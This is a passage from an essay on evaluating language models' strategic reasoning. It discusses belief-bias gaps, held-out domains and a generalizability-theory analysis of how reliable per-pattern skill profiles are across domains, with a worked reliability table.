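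The gap depended on the form of the argument. It was small for simple chains like the one about cats, and adding steps to a chain did not make it much larger, but it was more than 30 points for arguments of the form "A or B; not A; therefore B". An evaluator therefore cannot measure the effect of conflicting knowledge on one kind of problem and subtract the same amount from another.

Asking the models whether the conclusion was believable, in a separate step before they judged the logic, cut the average gap from 14 points to 7. Putting both requests in one prompt did not help. Since the logic they needed was the same, at least half of the original gap came from how the models handled the conflict between believability and logic. A model that fails on a misleading story may therefore still reason well once it has noticed the conflict. Misleading items should be mixed with ordinary ones, or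 a model could learn to expect a trick every time.

Held-out domains, which the builder keeps secret until the model has finished training, guard against a different problem, which is that the model may have practised on the test. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on the best moves for some of KUMO's medical tasks. The models then did well on other medical tasks but badly in most other domains, and they scored close to chance in the fantasy world. Someone who tested them only on medicine would have thought they had learned to reason.

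Using a held-out domain prevents a model from benefiting from practice on that domain's items, but the model may still have read about the subject on the web. The domain also stops being held out once its items are public. A low score in a new domain does not show what went wrong, so the evaluator still needs the bare games and the fact sheets.

### How reliable a pattern profile can be

Even a fully crossed benchmark can measure a model's strengths unreliably, because a model may be good at signalling in finance and bad at it in law. Generalizability theory, a branch of educational testing, deals with this kind of problem. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) describes it as the study of how far a score from one set of conditions carries over to others that would have been equally acceptable. Here, the conditions are the domains and the items.

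Begin by subtracting the average model's score from each item, so that differences in difficulty drop out. What remains of a model's score on an item is

score = model + model-by-pattern + model-by-domain + three-way interaction + item error.

The model term is the model's overall ability. The model-by-pattern term is how much better or worse the model does on one pattern, such as signalling, across all domains. The model-by-domain term is how much better or worse the model does in one domain, such as medicine, across all patterns. The three-way interaction covers strengths that appear only in one combination, such as signalling in medicine. Item error is everything specific to a single item or attempt.

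A pattern profile is the model's average on each pattern minus its overall average. The model term is the same for every pattern, so it cancels. If all patterns use the same domains in equal proportions, the model-by-domain terms cancel as well. The profile then contains the model-by-pattern effect, which is what the evaluator wants, plus two kinds of noise. With D domains and N items per pattern, averaging divides the variance of the three-way interaction by D and the variance of the item error by N. Reliability is the share of the variance that is not noise:

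R = V(model-by-pattern) ÷ [V(model-by-pattern) + V(three-way)/D + V(item)/N].

Suppose the three variances are 25, 75 and 2,400, in squared percentage points. The first means models typically differ by about 5 points in skill at a given pattern, after allowing for overall ability. The third is roughly what right-or-wrong marking produces when models get 60% of items right, because 60 × 40 = 2,400. The table compares three designs with 300 items per pattern.

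| Domains shared by all patterns | Items per pattern in each domain | Calculation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 300 | 25 ÷ (25 + 75 + 8) | 0.23 |
| **6** | 50 | 25 ÷ (25 + 12.5 + 8) | 0.55 |
| **30** | 10 | 25 ÷ (25 + 2.5 + 8) | 0.70 |

A reliability of 0.23 means that the profiles from this benchmark and a similar one in a different domain would have a correlation of only about 0.23. More items would hardly help, because reliability in one domain cannot exceed 25 ÷ (25 + 75) = 0.25. Spreading the same 300 items over six domains would more than double the reliability. If each pattern had its own domain, the model-by-domain terms would no longer cancel. With a model-by-domain variance of 100, reliability would fall to 25 ÷ (25 + 100 + 75 + 8) = 0.12.

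Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found the same kind of ceiling in benchmarks where a language model grades the answers. Judges disagree about which systems are best, and more questions do not reduce that disagreement. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, two judges with 30 questions were as reliable as one judge with 77, and no number of questions brought a single judge to a reliability of 0.8. But the disagreement almost vanished when the judges compared two answers instead of scoring each one separately. Better item design might similarly reduce the three-way interaction. If some of it comes from badly matched stories, matching them better would take less work than adding domains.

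The right design also depends on how the results will be used. A hospital that will use a model only in medicine does not care whether the model's strength at signalling carries over to law. The three-way interaction is part of what the hospital wants to measure, so 300 medical items per pattern give it a reliability of (25 + 75) ÷ (25 + 75 + 8) = 0.93. The same items would be nearly useless for supporting a general claim about the model.

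These figures depend on invented variances, and real ones would be hard to estimate. Suppose a builder tested 15 models on three patterns in six domains, with 50 items for each combination of pattern and domain, or 900 items in total. If the true model-by-pattern variance were 25, the estimate would still have a standard error of about 12. The variance would also be smaller if the models were more alike. When Anand kept only ten leading models, differences between systems made up 1.9% to 4.2% of the variance in scores on three of the four sets of questions.

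The formula also treats the domains as a fair sample of those the reader cares about. Six kinds of banking would count as six domains, but results from them would be weak evidence about performance in medicine. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) uses a different statistical model, in which an LLM's chance of answering an item correctly depends on a separate ability for each domain. Applied to strategic items, it could not represent skill at signalling across all domains unless the builder also added an ability for each pattern.

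### When knowing the facts is part of the strategy

A critic could say that none of these remedies can separate domain knowledge from strategic ability. The cleaning problem supplies figures that a real manager would have to estimate. To estimate them, the manager would need to know that visitors can also bring in infections and judge how much of the risk the contractor controls, which could count as medical knowledge or strategic reasoning. A test that supplies the figures may have removed the hardest part of the strategy. Lin and colleagues make a similar concession about KUMO, accepting that real tasks involve acquiring and retrieving knowledge as well as reasoning with it.

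Their results also suggest that knowledge and reasoning go together. KUMO supplies the facts, yet models' success on it correlated strongly with their scores on MMLU-Pro, which tests a great deal of knowledge. This doesn't show that the two are the same ability, because larger or better-trained models may improve at both, just as older children tend to be both taller and better at reading. Comparing models of very different strength will therefore rarely separate knowledge from reasoning.

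The remedies work even if a model has no separate faculties for knowledge and strategy, because the evaluator only has to change one part of an item and measure how the score changes. If a fact sheet raises a model's score by 20 points, then missing facts had lowered its score by about 20 points on those items, however the model stores or uses facts. The critic is right, though, that the effect may differ from pattern to pattern. If the sheet adds 20 points on bonus problems and 2 on auctions, the evaluator should report both figures, because no single figure describes the effect of missing knowledge.

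The variance model can show how far the objection holds for a particular set of models and tasks. If the three-way interaction were close to zero, strength at a pattern would carry over between domains and a single signalling score would be useful. With the invented variances of 75 and 25, most of a model's strength at signalling in medicine would be specific to that combination. Something similar happens with people. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) found that the largest source of variation in students' marks was how well each student did on a particular task, after accounting for the student's general level and the task's difficulty. Examiners still treat writing ability as meaningful, but they set several tasks to measure it. When a job involves only one kind of writing, an employer can test that kind directly.
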